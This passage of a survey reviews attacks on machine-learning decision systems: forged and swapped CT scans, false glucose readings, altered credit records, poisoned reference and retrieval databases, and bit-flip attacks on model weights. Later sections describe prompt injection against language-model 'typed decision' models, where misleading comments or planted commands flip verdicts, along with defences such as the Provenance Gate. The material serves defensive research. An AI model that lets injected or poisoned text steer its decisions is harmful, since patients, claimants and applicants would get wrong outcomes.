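Replacing only part of a record is much easier to spot than replacing all of it. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) cut ten real cancerous growths out of CT scans and pasted one into each of ten healthy patients' scans. A radiologist who knew that some scans were fake identified all ten, but also called three of ten authentic scans fake. The noise in the pasted tissue did not match the noise around it, and some of the growths cut across airways. A scan swapped whole would not contain these clues, because they all come from the join between one patient's tissue and another's.

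No experiment is needed to predict how a swap affects the model, because a model gives the same image the same score. An attacker who knows the other patient's verdict can therefore predict the victim's, unless the model also uses facts from the victim's own record, such as age. It is harder to say how often staff would notice a swap, because Mirsky and colleagues never replaced a whole scan, and the main experiments on glucose readings and credit applications also altered records instead of exchanging them.

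An attacker can change many verdicts without knowing any of them. Suppose the eye clinic refers 10% of its patients. If someone replaces a referred patient's photograph with one chosen at random, the patient has about a 90% chance of losing the referral. If someone shuffles all the photographs among the patients, about 18% of verdicts are expected to change (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), yet the clinic still refers 10% of its patients.

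To catch a swap, staff have to compare the record with something they know about the person from another source. A radiologist might notice that the patient in the scan is the wrong sex, or has a kidney that surgeons removed years ago. Software could compare the pattern of blood vessels in a new retinal photograph with last year's. Neither method helps much with a new patient who has no earlier images. Hospitals check identity when a patient arrives for a scan, to avoid accidental mix-ups, but they do so before the scan reaches the database. A swapped loan application is even harder to catch because it is a row of numbers with no physical features to compare, so the lender would have to check the figures with the employer or the credit bureau.

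### Cancer added to and removed from CT scans

Mirsky and colleagues also built CT-GAN, software that alters scans more convincingly than cutting and pasting. It uses generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images and another tries to distinguish them from real ones, so the fakes become harder to recognise during training. The group trained one version on lung nodules (small round growths) of 10 to 16 millimetres, which may be cancerous, and another on harmless nodules below 3 millimetres. Each version redraws a small block of a patient's scan to fit the surrounding tissue, the first to add apparent cancer and the second to remove it.

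The training material was a free public collection of 888 scans, so an attacker could prepare without access to the target hospital. Changing a patient's scan, however, requires access to either the server that stores the images or the network that carries them. With one hospital's permission, the group placed an interception device beside a CT scanner and captured an unencrypted scan of a medical dummy as it crossed the network. The hospital's software supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, told the group that its customers did not normally encrypt this traffic.

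Three radiologists with two, five and seven years' experience then each examined 100 scans. They did not know about the tampering when they read the first 80, which included 30 scans with cancer added, 30 with every nodule removed and 20 untouched. The researchers then told them about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, five with cancer added, five with it removed and ten untouched. A screening model that had won a $1 million competition for lung-cancer diagnosis in 2017 also assessed the first 80 scans. The table shows how often the tampering produced the wrong diagnosis, counting each scan once for each radiologist who read it.

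| Tampering | Radiologists, before the warning | Radiologists, after the warning | Screening model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer added | 89 of 90 readings | 9 of 15 readings | 30 of 30 scans |
| Cancer removed | 81 of 90 readings | 13 of 15 readings | 26 of 30 scans |

On the untouched scans in the first batch, the radiologists and the model found 97.5% of the cancer patients on average and raised no false alarms, so the tampering explains nearly all of these errors. The radiologists thought a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy.

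Some of the published percentages disagree with these counts. The paper's introduction gives success rates of 99% for adding cancer and 94% for removing it, falling to 60% and 87% after the warning. Its results section gives 99.2% and 95.8%, falling to 70% and 90%. The higher rates come from counting the screening model as a fourth reader that was wrong every time. For added cancer after the warning, for example, the radiologists made 9 errors in 15 readings (60%), and including five model errors in five readings gives 14 in 20 (70%). But the patient-by-patient counts show that the model still diagnosed cancer in four of the 30 scans from which the group had removed it, and that the radiologists missed removed cancer in 90% of readings, not 94%. The "100%" for the model is therefore too high, but the overall picture is the same.

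The warning helped with added cancers but made little difference to removed ones, which leave nothing obvious to examine. When the radiologists had to locate removed nodules, they identified 2 of the 30 sites and wrongly picked 5 unaltered ones. The results after the warning are rough because there were only five scans of each tampered kind. One radiologist also learned to recognise a pattern in the fakes that might not appear in images from a different generator.

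Solaiyappan and Wen (2021), in *Machine Learning Based Medical Image Deepfake Detection*, trained eight kinds of classifier to separate CT-GAN's images from untouched ones, which the radiologists could not do. On whole slices, three older methods reached about 95% accuracy, while five deep neural networks reached only 43% to 61%, probably because they had so few training examples. Cropping each image to the area around the nodule raised the networks' accuracy to between 63% and 71%, and then adding flipped, shifted and rotated copies to the data raised it to between 95% and 99%.

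However, the cropping depends on knowing where to look. The researchers acknowledge that nobody will know the site of a removed tumour in practice, so this version of the method is useful only for added cancers. The study also used only 106 tampered images, all made by CT-GAN, and image generators have improved greatly since 2019. Mirsky and colleagues had already found that a forgery detector based on camera noise did not work on their scans without adaptation, because a CT scanner reconstructs its images mathematically, which changes the noise. A detector that looks for fake tissue would also be useless against a swap, because a swap adds no fake tissue.

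### Blood glucose readings

Editing a glucose record is much simpler than forging a scan, because the record is a short list of numbers. Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024), in *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, attacked a model that predicts a patient's glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead. Apps can use such predictions to recommend insulin. The researchers chose a published model because the manufacturer of the app they had in mind keeps its model secret. They put no patients at risk because they used existing data, from six people with type 1 diabetes whose sensors had taken readings about every five minutes for eight weeks.

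The hypothetical attacker can change only the sensor's readings, as they are sent to the phone, and does not know the model's structure or parameters. Meals, insulin doses and finger-prick measurements remain correct, but the attacker can read them by compromising the phone. A flaw that only exposes data may seem minor, but it can help an attacker choose more effective false readings.

To keep each false reading physically possible, the group allowed only values from 125 to 499 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) for a fasting patient and from 180 to 499 after a meal. The lower limits are the points at which doctors consider glucose high, and 499 was the highest value in the data. The table gives the share of cases in which the model then wrongly predicted high glucose.

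| True state | Timing | Least affected patient | Most affected patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Fasting | 67.4% | 100% |
| Normal | After a meal | 44.2% | 97.9% |
| Low | Fasting | 72.4% | 100% |
| Low | After a meal | 28.0% | 100% |

The attack worked better on fasting patients because their readings needed a smaller change for it to succeed. The mistakes in the lower half of the table are the most dangerous because a patient whose glucose is already low could receive insulin that lowers it further.

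In effect, these figures measure how far the model follows a run of false high readings when the other data are correct. They do not show how small a change is enough, because the limits already forced every false reading to be high. The stated limits also apply to each value separately, so they would allow a reading of 300 five minutes after a reading of 90. A reading of 300 is possible for a person with diabetes, but such a sudden rise would look odd. A check on how fast the readings change might catch some of these attacks.

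Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from the Good Ones*, extended the experiment to 12 patients and looked at why some were more vulnerable. They scored each patient's risk over time, with higher scores for larger and more dangerous false predictions. For example, a low reading mistaken for a high one counted 64 points, and a high one mistaken for normal counted 4. They chose these weights themselves because they had no clinical specialist to consult. Of the three patients grouped as less vulnerable, two had the highest ratios of normal to abnormal readings in their genuine data. This suggests that false highs are less effective against patients with a larger share of normal readings, though 12 patients are too few to be sure.

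The researchers then used this difference to train anomaly detectors, programs that flag readings unlike the ones they learned from. Training on the three less vulnerable patients instead of all 12 raised recall, the share of false readings caught, by up to 27.5%, with little loss of precision. Another detector caught every false reading both before and after its training data was cut by 75%. Leaving out the other patients probably helped because a detector trained on very erratic readings learns to treat erratic readings as normal. However, the researchers tested the detectors with the same attack software they had used to sort the patients, and an attacker who knew about a detector could try to choose readings that it accepts.

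The same research group has also tried to predict, before a device is sold, where false readings could enter it. Hallajiyan and colleagues designed SAMD to match known vulnerabilities to medical devices and describe how an attacker might use each one to reach the model. In tests on five authorised devices, it took at most 192 seconds. The reported 95.3% accuracy of these scenarios is based on a language model's grading, which is weaker evidence than a test on a real device. SAMD retrieves only the ten most recent vulnerabilities for each technology, so it could miss an older one in equipment that nobody updates.

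Mitra and colleagues cite a study of more than 966 medical devices that found 993 vulnerabilities, 160 of which had publicly available exploits. But they note that, as of 2025, the automated insulin delivery systems on the US market did not use machine learning. Machine-learning dose predictors generally recommend a dose to a patient or doctor, who can question it.

### Loan and credit-card applications

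Studies of credit models report effects ranging from a modest loss of accuracy to almost complete failure. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) used nearly 400,000 loans from Lending Club, a US peer-to-peer lending platform. They allowed changes only in fields that an applicant could plausibly manipulate: income, debt-to-income ratio, the balance on revolving credit such as credit cards, the share of that credit in use, the purpose of the loan and the postcode. The gradient-based attacks could change only the first four. Two of these attacks could move each field by up to a tenth of its range, while a third had no fixed limit and searched for the smallest change that would flip the verdict.

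The researchers measured accuracy mainly by ROC AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen repaid loan better than a randomly chosen defaulted one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The attacks lowered it from 0.904 to 0.862 for logistic regression and to 0.856 at worst for a more complex neural network. Randomly corrupting the permitted fields, with no knowledge of the model, did about as much harm. A tenth of a range is not always a small change. Incomes in the data ranged up to $8.7 million before the researchers removed outliers.

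ROC AUC measures how well a model ranks loans, so the counts of predicted defaults are closer to a flip rate. For logistic regression, they fell from about 17,230 to 15,950 in a test set of about 62,600 loans. That is a net change of about 2% of all verdicts, so the true flip rate could be higher. For a large lender, 2% of decisions still involves a lot of money, but most applicants could not have gained approval this way.

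Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary on the Table*, report attack success rates of 95.7% to 100% against eight models trained on a credit-card approval dataset. Their attacker sees only the model's verdicts and can change any field as long as the value remains valid. The attack makes up to ten rounds of changes and concentrates on the fields that most influence the verdict. Logistic regression, which lost little in the Lending Club study, gave the attacker's chosen verdict 97.4% of the time.

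The gap comes mainly from which fields the attacker may edit. In the Lending Club data, the interest rate correlated most strongly with repayment, but the lender sets it, so the applicant can't change it. Niewzwaag and colleagues also ran a preliminary test that let the two size-limited attacks change any field. At the same strength, ROC AUC fell to 0.78 with one attack and 0.74 with the other. At four times the strength, the lower AUC was 0.07, so the model scored the defaulter above the reliable borrower in 93% of pairs.

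The studies also count success differently. Kazoom and colleagues kept changing an application until the verdict flipped or they reached the limit on rounds, whereas Niewzwaag and colleagues mostly limited the size of the changes and measured the effect on the whole set. Some of the high success rates mean little, as one of the eight models was right only 53% of the time before the attack. The attack matters as much as the model. Kazoom and colleagues list earlier attacks on the same dataset that succeeded in only 32% of cases against a decision tree and 60% against logistic regression, although those models were not identical to theirs.

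The less restricted results are more relevant to tampering, because the limits in the Lending Club study describe an applicant who lies on a form, which is evasion. An intruder with write access to the lender's database can also change the credit history, the interest rate and anything else stored there. The lender can limit this by fetching the credit history again from the credit bureau just before the model runs, so that edits to the stored copy have no effect.

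An intruder who edits many fields also risks producing a record that looks wrong. In *TabAttackBench*, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) point out that an altered number in a table is easier to notice than a slightly altered pixel. They therefore propose judging attacks by how many fields they change, how far the values move, how unusual the result is among genuine records, and whether the changes fall on fields that normally vary little. They compared five attacks on four models across 11 datasets and found that success depended heavily on the data. On one dataset nearly every attack succeeded against most of the models, while on another the newer neural networks required larger changes than logistic regression did. A single success rate is therefore a poor guide to how a different lender's model would fare.

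Niewzwaag and colleagues trained a neural network on falsified loan applications to protect it against tampering. On the kind of attack it was trained on, it reached a ROC AUC of 0.952 to 0.959, compared with 0.903 on honest applications. It probably scored higher because it had learned to recognise traces of the attack software as well as signs of a bad loan. The protection transferred well between similar attacks but poorly to random corruption, and there is no reason to expect it to work when a reliable borrower's genuine record is swapped in.

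### Limiting the harm from a wrong output

Another approach is to accept that the model will sometimes be wrong and limit what its output can do. *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) is an insulin delivery system in which a machine-learning model proposes a dose and a much simpler program checks it. The simpler program, called the reactive safe model, calculates a dose from current glucose and the insulin already in the body, without trying to predict meals.

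The check relies on all correct dosing methods delivering about the same total insulin over a long enough period and differing mainly in timing. People with type 1 diabetes need some background insulin even when they do not eat, so GlucOS lets the machine-learning model deliver up to three hours' worth of background insulin more than the safe model would. Beyond that, the system cuts the model's doses to stay within the limit. If the model was wrong and no meal follows, the body's own glucose production uses up the extra insulin over the next few hours.

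The group tested this on 21 virtual patients in a simulator approved by the FDA. With a good model, the patients spent 88.4% of the time in the healthy range of 70 to 180 mg/dL. When the researchers multiplied every dose by ten, this fell to zero, and the patients' glucose was dangerously low all the time. With the limit in place, the same tenfold overdose left them in range 78.2% of the time, above the 70% that the American Diabetes Association recommends. The limit slightly reduced time in range with a good model, by 0.6 percentage points in adults and up to 2.9 in adolescents. Only one real person had used the full system for insulin delivery, and six others had tried only its alerts, so the evidence for its safety under attack comes from simulation.

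The method suits insulin because a dose is a quantity that a program can reduce. A lender could similarly cap the loan that a model may approve without review. The method is much harder to apply to eye screening, where the dangerous error is a missed referral, because a decision not to refer isn't a quantity that can be reduced.

The limit protects against a bad model but not against bad data. The group explicitly assumed that the glucose sensor and its connection were sound. Both the machine-learning model and the safe model use that sensor's readings, so if someone changes a reading from 90 to 250 in transit, the safe model will also calculate too large a dose, which raises the limit.

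## Tampered reference data and text added to a case

Someone can change a verdict without touching the case record or the model's weights, because many systems also read other material when they decide. A pharmacy program that checks prescriptions against a list of dangerous drug combinations will approve any combination that someone has deleted from the list. If a program that sorts insurance claims reads the comments attached to each claim, anyone who can post a comment can influence the result. A misleading comment counts as evasion if its author was entitled to post it, and as tampering if an intruder wrote it into the record.

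### How one wrong database entry spreads

An error in a biological database can spread widely without any attacker. In 2008, the public database of the NCBI, a US government centre for biological data, received a gene sequence from the gut bacterium *Gemmiger formicilis*. Around 2012 or 2013, the entry acquired a label that wrongly placed the bacterium among the alpha-proteobacteria. Other databases copied the label, and scientists at meetings began to remark on how many alpha-proteobacteria they were finding in human stool. According to Dumitras and Pop, in *Toward a “Poisoner’s Handbook” for Biological Databases*, the correction came before the error affected published results, but it did not reach every copy, and the classification website itis.gov still listed the old label in April 2026. When several databases share a copied error, their agreement can look like independent confirmation.

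Researchers have found extensive contamination of human genome sequences with the bacterium *Mycoplasma*. Many diagnostic tests first remove the patient's own DNA from a sample by comparing it with a human reference sequence. If that reference contains *Mycoplasma*, this step may also remove the bacterial DNA that the test is meant to find. An infected patient could then test negative even though the sample and the program are intact.

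A falsified entry would be among many records that are already wrong or incomplete. Dumitras and Pop cite an estimate that 18% of genomic records for microorganisms relevant to biodefence list the wrong species or subtype, and that about 60% omit where the sample came from. Nobody knows whether a deliberately altered sequence would be detected when someone submitted it to the public databases.

### Altered entries in retrieval databases

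Many language-model systems that answer medical or legal questions use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database for relevant passages and the model writes its answer from them. An attacker who can add a passage to the database and get the search to select it can influence the answer without access to the model.

He (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, tested such tampering on official guidance to the UK building regulations, divided into 850 passages. The 150 test questions asked for specific values, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. With five false passages added per question, the system gave the attacker's value and omitted the correct one in 33 of 150 answers (22%). A separate attack on the knowledge graph, a map of linked facts that the software builds from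 the documents, succeeded on 22 questions. The tone of the answers gave readers little warning, since accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points under the text attack while the share of strongly assertive answers fell by only 4.3.

Fewer passages can be enough. In tests on general-knowledge questions, *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) reports that one false passage produced the attacker's answer to 35 of 100 questions, and five passages produced it for 77. On a different set of questions, the figures were 42 and 59. In most successful cases, one of the added passages alone reproduced the wrong answer.

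An attacker can also mislead a model with outdated guidance, without writing anything false. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 examples of guidance in medicine, law, software and platform policy that later guidance had reversed. Each model was given one document supporting the old answer, and only questions it had answered correctly without the document were counted. When the instructions told the models to follow the document, the larger Llama model gave up 91% of its correct medical answers and the larger Qwen model gave up 85%. GPT-5.5, a more capable commercial model, gave up 74 of 83. Without that instruction, the rates for Llama and Qwen fell to 30% and 37%.

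Someone with write access to a hospital's guideline library could therefore cause harm by restoring an old version of a file. The file would be genuine, so its signature would still verify. The models in the experiment were poor at inferring from dates alone that a document had expired. When the prompt specified when the advice stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases tested. Storing an expiry date with each guideline would help if an attacker could not edit that too.

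There is less evidence on medical images and computer security. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes an attack that alters images so that a search selects them more often. In one case study, the rate at which the altered images appeared in the top five search results rose from 0.01% to 5%, although the attacker did not know what users would ask. This rate measures how often the images reach the model, not how often a diagnosis changes.

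In security, *RAG-targeted Adversarial Attack on LLM-based Threat Detection and Mitigation Framework* (2025) targets a system that looks up descriptions of each detected intrusion and the affected device before it recommends a response. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) plants false rules in a policy database, but counts the attack as successful when any false rule reaches the model, so its success rate doesn't measure how often decisions are wrong. It also cites an earlier attack, PoisonedRAG, which succeeded 90% of the time with five texts per question. The same number of passages changed only 22% of the building-regulation answers, so the rate for one system poorly predicts the rate for another.

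### Typed decision models

A typed decision model reads a description of a case and returns a decision in a fixed format, so software can act on it without interpreting prose. The best-known is Jev, from the company TypeSafe, which returns the probability that a statement is true, one option from a list, or a score on a scale. A customer-service program could use it to decide whether to escalate a complaint, which team should handle it and how urgent it is.

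According to *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), services usually carry out a decision automatically when the model's confidence exceeds a threshold, and send the other cases to a person. The fixed output format prevents unexpected text but not wrong decisions. The input to these models often mixes the case record with material from outsiders, such as customers' replies or anonymous comments.

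### Comments that add no facts

If an outsider adds a new fact to a case, a changed verdict may be correct. For example, a comment that a claimant's house burned down should, if true, affect an insurer's decision. In *Same Facts, Different Decision* (November 2026), Wang, Chi and Jiang therefore tested how far comments that add no facts could move Jev's verdicts. They reason that the right decision depends only on the facts and the rule, so if Jev's verdict was right before such a comment and then changes, the new verdict must be wrong.

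The researchers built an attack called LEVER. The attacker can add up to ten comments of at most 400 characters, each of which the application labels as external, and can query the model up to 100 times per case to see how its probabilities change. The attacker cannot change the record or the question. One language model writes comments that argue for a different reading of the existing facts or of the question. Another, which is not given the right answer, rejects any comment that adds a fact, contradicts the record, gives an order or claims official status. In one example, a sarcastic review described something as "best enjoyed by frat boys", and Jev correctly rated the review as negative. Two comments that interpreted the phrase as praise changed the rating to neutral.

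The test set had 100 yes-or-no questions about passages, 100 multiple-choice questions about long narratives and 100 reviews to rate. LEVER attacked the 216 items that Jev had answered correctly and flipped 75 of them, or 34.7%. That rate includes only flips that crossed the decision boundary by a clear margin, and counting every flip gives 44.9%. When the researchers sent each of the 75 successful inputs five more times, 72 gave the wrong verdict every time. An independent language model found a rule violation in ten of the 75. Excluding those leaves 65, or 30.1%.

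Five other typed models did worse than Jev. LEVER flipped 47% to 67% of their correct decisions, against 15% to 31% of Jev's on the same items, with 54 to 89 items per model. Jev was most vulnerable on the long narratives, where 66% of its correct decisions flipped, compared with 22% on the yes-or-no questions and 19% on the reviews. A question about a long story leaves more room for interpretation, which makes the comments more effective.

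The claim that every flip is an error has the weakest support. Two human annotators examined 30 successful attacks and did not both find a new fact in any of them. But they barely agreed on whether the added text would change the right decision, even after the researchers clarified the instructions. The claim therefore rests more on the argument about facts and rules than on human judgement. A critic could also object that arguing for a new reading of the question amounts to changing the question. When such comments were not allowed, LEVER still flipped 15 of 58 items, compared with 20 when they were.

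### Comparing LEVER with other attacks

Wang, Chi and Jiang also ran three earlier attacks on the same test set. Two are from the first version of JevAdvBench and add a fixed note to the case. One note is neutral, and the other is an observer's opinion that names a wrong answer. The third attack, from Xu, Song and colleagues' *JevOut* (2026), inserts natural-sounding sentences into the record without a label. The table gives the percentage of Jev's correct decisions that each attack flipped.

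| Text added | Yes-or-no questions | Long narratives | Reviews | All | All, excluding attacks that broke the rules on added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (same query again) | 0 | 4.4 | 0 | 1.4 | n/a |
| Neutral note | 0 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 | n/a |
| Observer's opinion | 0 | 50.0 | 5.3 | 17.1 | n/a |
| JevOut | 26.9 | 59.7 | 98.4 | 56.6 | 10.9 |
| LEVER | 22.0 | 65.7 | 19.0 | 34.7 | 30.1 |

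The claim that LEVER is 2.8 times as effective as the strongest earlier attack comes from the last column. JevOut's lead in the overall figures comes from the reviews, where the decision was a choice among five separate options for JevOut but a score on a scale for LEVER. On the other two sets combined, the attacks had almost the same success rate, with JevOut flipping 65 of 160 decisions and LEVER 64 of 158.

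The share of JevOut's flips that are real errors is probably well above the share that passes the stricter test in the last column. Of its 125 successes, 99 added a new fact, but a new fact does not always change the right answer. Xu and colleagues had three people assess 250 successful additions from their own experiments, and a majority judged that 91.6% were natural, preserved the right answer and added no decisive evidence. In those experiments, JevOut redirected 61.4% of 508 correct Jev decisions overall, and 40.0% of those on legal reasoning about European human-rights cases.

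JevAdvBench has also changed since Wang, Chi and Jiang tested it. In the current version, a language model proposes edits and refines them according to Jev's answers. Hu and colleagues report that these attacks flip 46.3% of Jev's correct decisions, while resending an unchanged query gives a wrong answer only 0.17% of the time. In a sample of 465 cases, a single attempt flipped 13.1% of decisions, while the full search flipped 43.2%.

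Published results differ on whether plain commands work. Wang, Chi and Jiang cite a result that instructions planted in the input steer only 1.8% of Jev's decisions to the attacker's choice. In JevAdvBench, commands to ignore the task flipped 92.0% of decisions, and flawed arguments without any command flipped 77.2%. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) reports that one type of planted instruction succeeded 96.5% of the time in support routing, while another never worked in subscription cancellations. Commands evidently work in some settings, so an operator should not assume that a typed model ignores them.

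*S1-EC* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes another recent attack, which needs no repeated queries about the case it targets. It used 50 practice cases from each of four test sets to find which kinds of misleading text worked, then made one attempt at each new case. Against a newer version of Jev, it changed the verdict from right to wrong in 72% of all cases on average, or about 78% of those Jev had decided correctly. Its text can include invented review notes and false claims that the record is incomplete, which LEVER's rules would forbid. Three language models judged that the attack had not changed the right answer in about 97% of 400 sampled cases.

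The same text changed only 4% and 2% of decisions by Qwen-3.8-flash, an ordinary language model, on the two test sets tried. This result covers only one ordinary model, and the attack was built for typed models. Ordinary models have their own weaknesses. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, planted text that included fake guidelines led commercial models to give unsafe advice in 102 of 108 simulated conversations. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) found that adding misleading evidence to medical cases lowered diagnostic accuracy by up to 26.7 percentage points.

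A changed decision does not always cause harm, so *Poisoned into Action* (2026) records decisions, actions and security violations separately in its tests. When Wang, Li and colleagues connected a typed model to a larger system that chose software tools, their attack flipped 58.7% of decisions but led to a violation in only 24.0% of tasks, partly because the language model that acted on the decisions often refused to continue. Confidence thresholds offer less protection. Hu and colleagues found that when a service acted only on answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, 23.5% of the answers it acted on under attack were wrong.

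### The Provenance Gate

Wang, Chi and Jiang propose the Provenance Gate, a defence that asks the model to decide again without the text from unauthorised sources and accepts only that answer. It does not try to judge whether a comment is misleading.

Suppose an insurer covers damage from burst pipes but not from floods, and a claim's record says that a flood caused the damage. The model's verdict is "decline". A neighbour then posts a comment arguing that flood water is no different from water from a pipe, and the verdict changes to "approve". The gate uses the verdict from its second query, which leaves out the comment, so the insurer still declines the claim and gets a report that a comment changed the verdict. If the insurer's own assessor adds an entry saying that a burst pipe caused the damage, the gate includes that entry in the second query, and the verdict of "approve" stands.

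The gate always obtains the model's answer based on the record and authorised entries alone. Doing so only when the verdict changes would take fewer queries, but a hostile comment could then cancel out the assessor's correction. The verdict would still be "decline", so the gate would not make the second query.

The second query also has the model check whether any authorised entry changes the rule instead of the facts, for example an assessor's argument that the insurer should start covering floods. If the model's answer is not a clear "no", a changed verdict goes to a person. Cases that fall exactly on a decision boundary also go to a person.

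Outsiders provably cannot influence the result. The gate's output depends on the model's verdict on the record alone, its verdict on the record with authorised entries, and its answer to the question about rules. The model sees no text from outsiders when it produces any of these. Two cases that differ only in outsiders' comments therefore produce the same output, however clever the comments are. The proof does not cover accuracy, and the gate still returns the wrong answer if the model is wrong about the record and the authorised entries.

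The gate adds at most one query per case. It adds none if there are no authorised entries, because it can reuse the verdict from before the comments arrived. It does not need access to the model's weights.

The gate blocked all 75 successful attacks on Jev and all 225 on the other five models. Changes to the prompt, such as telling Jev to distrust the comments, blocked between 41% and 57% of the 75. When LEVER ran again with those defences in place, its successes fell by only 24% to 38%. Sending low-confidence answers to a person blocked 64% of the attacks, but 26% of the cases that Jev had decided correctly without any comments also went to a person.

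The gate scored perfectly because every added entry in these attacks came from an outsider, so it returned the earlier verdict. Deleting the comments would have worked just as well. Letting legitimate updates through is a harder test. On 18 small records with one authorised change each, the gate accepted every change when the model was Jev, but it wrongly held or escalated 45.5% of them with the smallest model. It also blocks outsiders who point out a real mistake, so an organisation that wants their help needs an authorised reviewer to read the comments.

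The proof assumes that the model gives the same answer to the same input and that the application labels the source of every entry correctly. The first assumption nearly holds for Jev, since only 1.4% of its correct decisions changed when the researchers repeated the query. Random variation could still cause a false alarm or an occasional wrong verdict, but an outsider's text could not steer that variation. The second assumption is much harder to guarantee.

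### When the record itself is altered

The gate detects influence by comparing answers with and without outsiders' entries, so it can't detect a change that is present in both. If an intruder raises the income in a loan applicant's record from $2,000 to $2,400, as in the earlier example, the model approves the loan both times, so the gate finds no disagreement. The gate also misses JevOut's sentences because they sit in the record without a label. The researchers acknowledge that the gate cannot tell trusted input from such text, or from entries supplied by an authorised source that an attacker has taken over.

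Reference data creates a similar problem. An application that looked up *Gemmiger* during the years it was mislabelled would have had good reason to treat the NCBI database as an authorised source.

Software can also lose source labels as it processes documents. One of the defences in He's building-regulations experiment withheld passages from any document not on an approved list. It caused no measurable loss of accuracy on honest questions, whereas a defence that checked the finished answers refused 69% to 80% of the questions under attack. But the software had already used all the documents to write the descriptions in its knowledge graph, and those descriptions did not record their sources. When a legitimate amendment was missing from the approved list, its wording still reached the model through the graph in 14 of 16 cases, the same route the false passages took. The thesis therefore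 recommends checking and logging documents before the software indexes them.

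## Corrupted weights that break a model

A classifier breaks when its output stops depending on the case. Suppose damage to memory changes the last bias in the eye clinic's model from −1.1 to −1,000. The summary numbers from each photograph still vary, but they move the total by only a unit or two, so every patient scores practically zero and nobody gets a referral. Damage deeper in the network has a similar effect. Each channel in a layer detects one kind of feature, such as an edge, across the whole image. If one stored number becomes enormous, its channel gives a huge output for every image, and the later layers can no longer distinguish between patients.

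The model's accuracy then drops to what guessing would achieve. Researchers call this chance accuracy, and many define it as the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it is about 0.1%. For a clinic that refers 10% of its patients, it is 90%, because a model that never refers anyone is right about every patient who didn't need a referral. A broken screening model could therefore have high overall accuracy while missing every patient who needed a referral.

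### Rowhammer

An attacker who can write to the model file can change the weights directly. Rowhammer lets an attacker without that permission change them in memory. Main memory, or DRAM, stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells form rows. The charge leaks away, so the hardware refreshes every row many times a second. Repeatedly reading one row speeds up the leak in the rows beside it, and a cell that loses too much charge before its next refresh changes value. This happens only in weak cells, whose positions differ from chip to chip. The attacker needs to run a program on the same machine as the model, and part of the model has to be stored in weak cells.

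The experiments on real hardware described below support Vassilev and colleagues' view that an ordinary program without administrator rights is enough. According to *Preventing Rowhammer Exploits via Low-Cost Domain-Aware Memory Allocation* (2024), researchers have demonstrated Rowhammer in memory from every major vendor since 2014, and a 2022 study found every recent DDR4 chip it tested vulnerable. DDR4 is a common type of main memory in desktops and servers.

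### Attackers who know the weights

In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) flipped one bit at a time in the 32-bit floating-point weights of 19 image classifiers and measured the accuracy after each flip. For the largest models, they tested only a sample of the weights. In most of the models, 40% to 50% of the weights contained a bit that, if flipped, could remove more than a tenth of the model's accuracy. Every model had at least one weight where a single flip removed over 90% of its accuracy. The harmful bits were mainly in the exponent.

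Storing weights as 8-bit integers seemed to stop a single bit flip from breaking a model, because one flip can't change such a weight by much. Converting a small digit-recognition network to this format reduced the share of vulnerable weights from 49% to zero.

*Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) showed that flipping several well-chosen bits could still break an 8-bit model. The attack uses the model's weights and a small sample of images to calculate which flips would increase its errors most. In simulation, flipping 13 of 93 million bits reduced the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, from 69.8% to 0.1%. Flipping 100 random bits reduced it by less than one percentage point.

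In *DeepHammer*, Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020) then carried out this kind of attack on real machines using Rowhammer. Between 2 and 24 bit flips reduced 12 different 8-bit networks to random guessing within minutes. The attacker had to know the weights, run a program on the same machine and have read access to the model file. The flips also had to be exact, because extra ones in the wrong places reduced the damage.

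A lender that trains its own model and keeps the file private would meet few of these conditions, but Yao and colleagues reply that many organisations deploy models whose weights anyone can download, and that attackers have ways of extracting private ones. Later attacks on language models have needed just as few flips. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) cites an attack that cut the accuracy of an 8-bit version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters from 67.3% to zero with three flips.

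### One flip on a graphics card

Most neural networks run on graphics cards, which have their own memory. In the 2025 GPUHammer experiment, Lin and colleagues hammered four sections of memory on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card, and found eight bits that flipped. They used four of these flips to attack five ImageNet classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights.

Two of the four flips hit the top exponent bit of a weight and caused the collapse mentioned earlier, from accuracies between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%. The other two hit mantissa bits and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The attack's success therefore depended on which bit of the stored number the weak cell held.

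These are the worst results from 50 attempts on each model, which took about half an hour and hit a different weight each time. The number of attempts matters little, because eight were enough on average to destroy more than 99% of a model's accuracy. The attacker did not have to pick a particular weight, as long as the flip changed the right bit of the weight it hit.

None of the flips fell on the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, so the attack did little harm to models in that format. This is weak evidence that 32-bit weights are safe, because only one bit in 32 is a top exponent bit, compared with one in 16 for 16-bit weights, and the researchers had very few flips to work with. They expected a longer search to find a usable one. A year later, Lin, Qu and colleagues produced at least 72,000 flips per gigabyte on each of four NVIDIA cards (*GPUThor*, 2026), so a shortage of weak cells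 no longer offers much protection on that hardware.

### Breaking a model without knowing its weights

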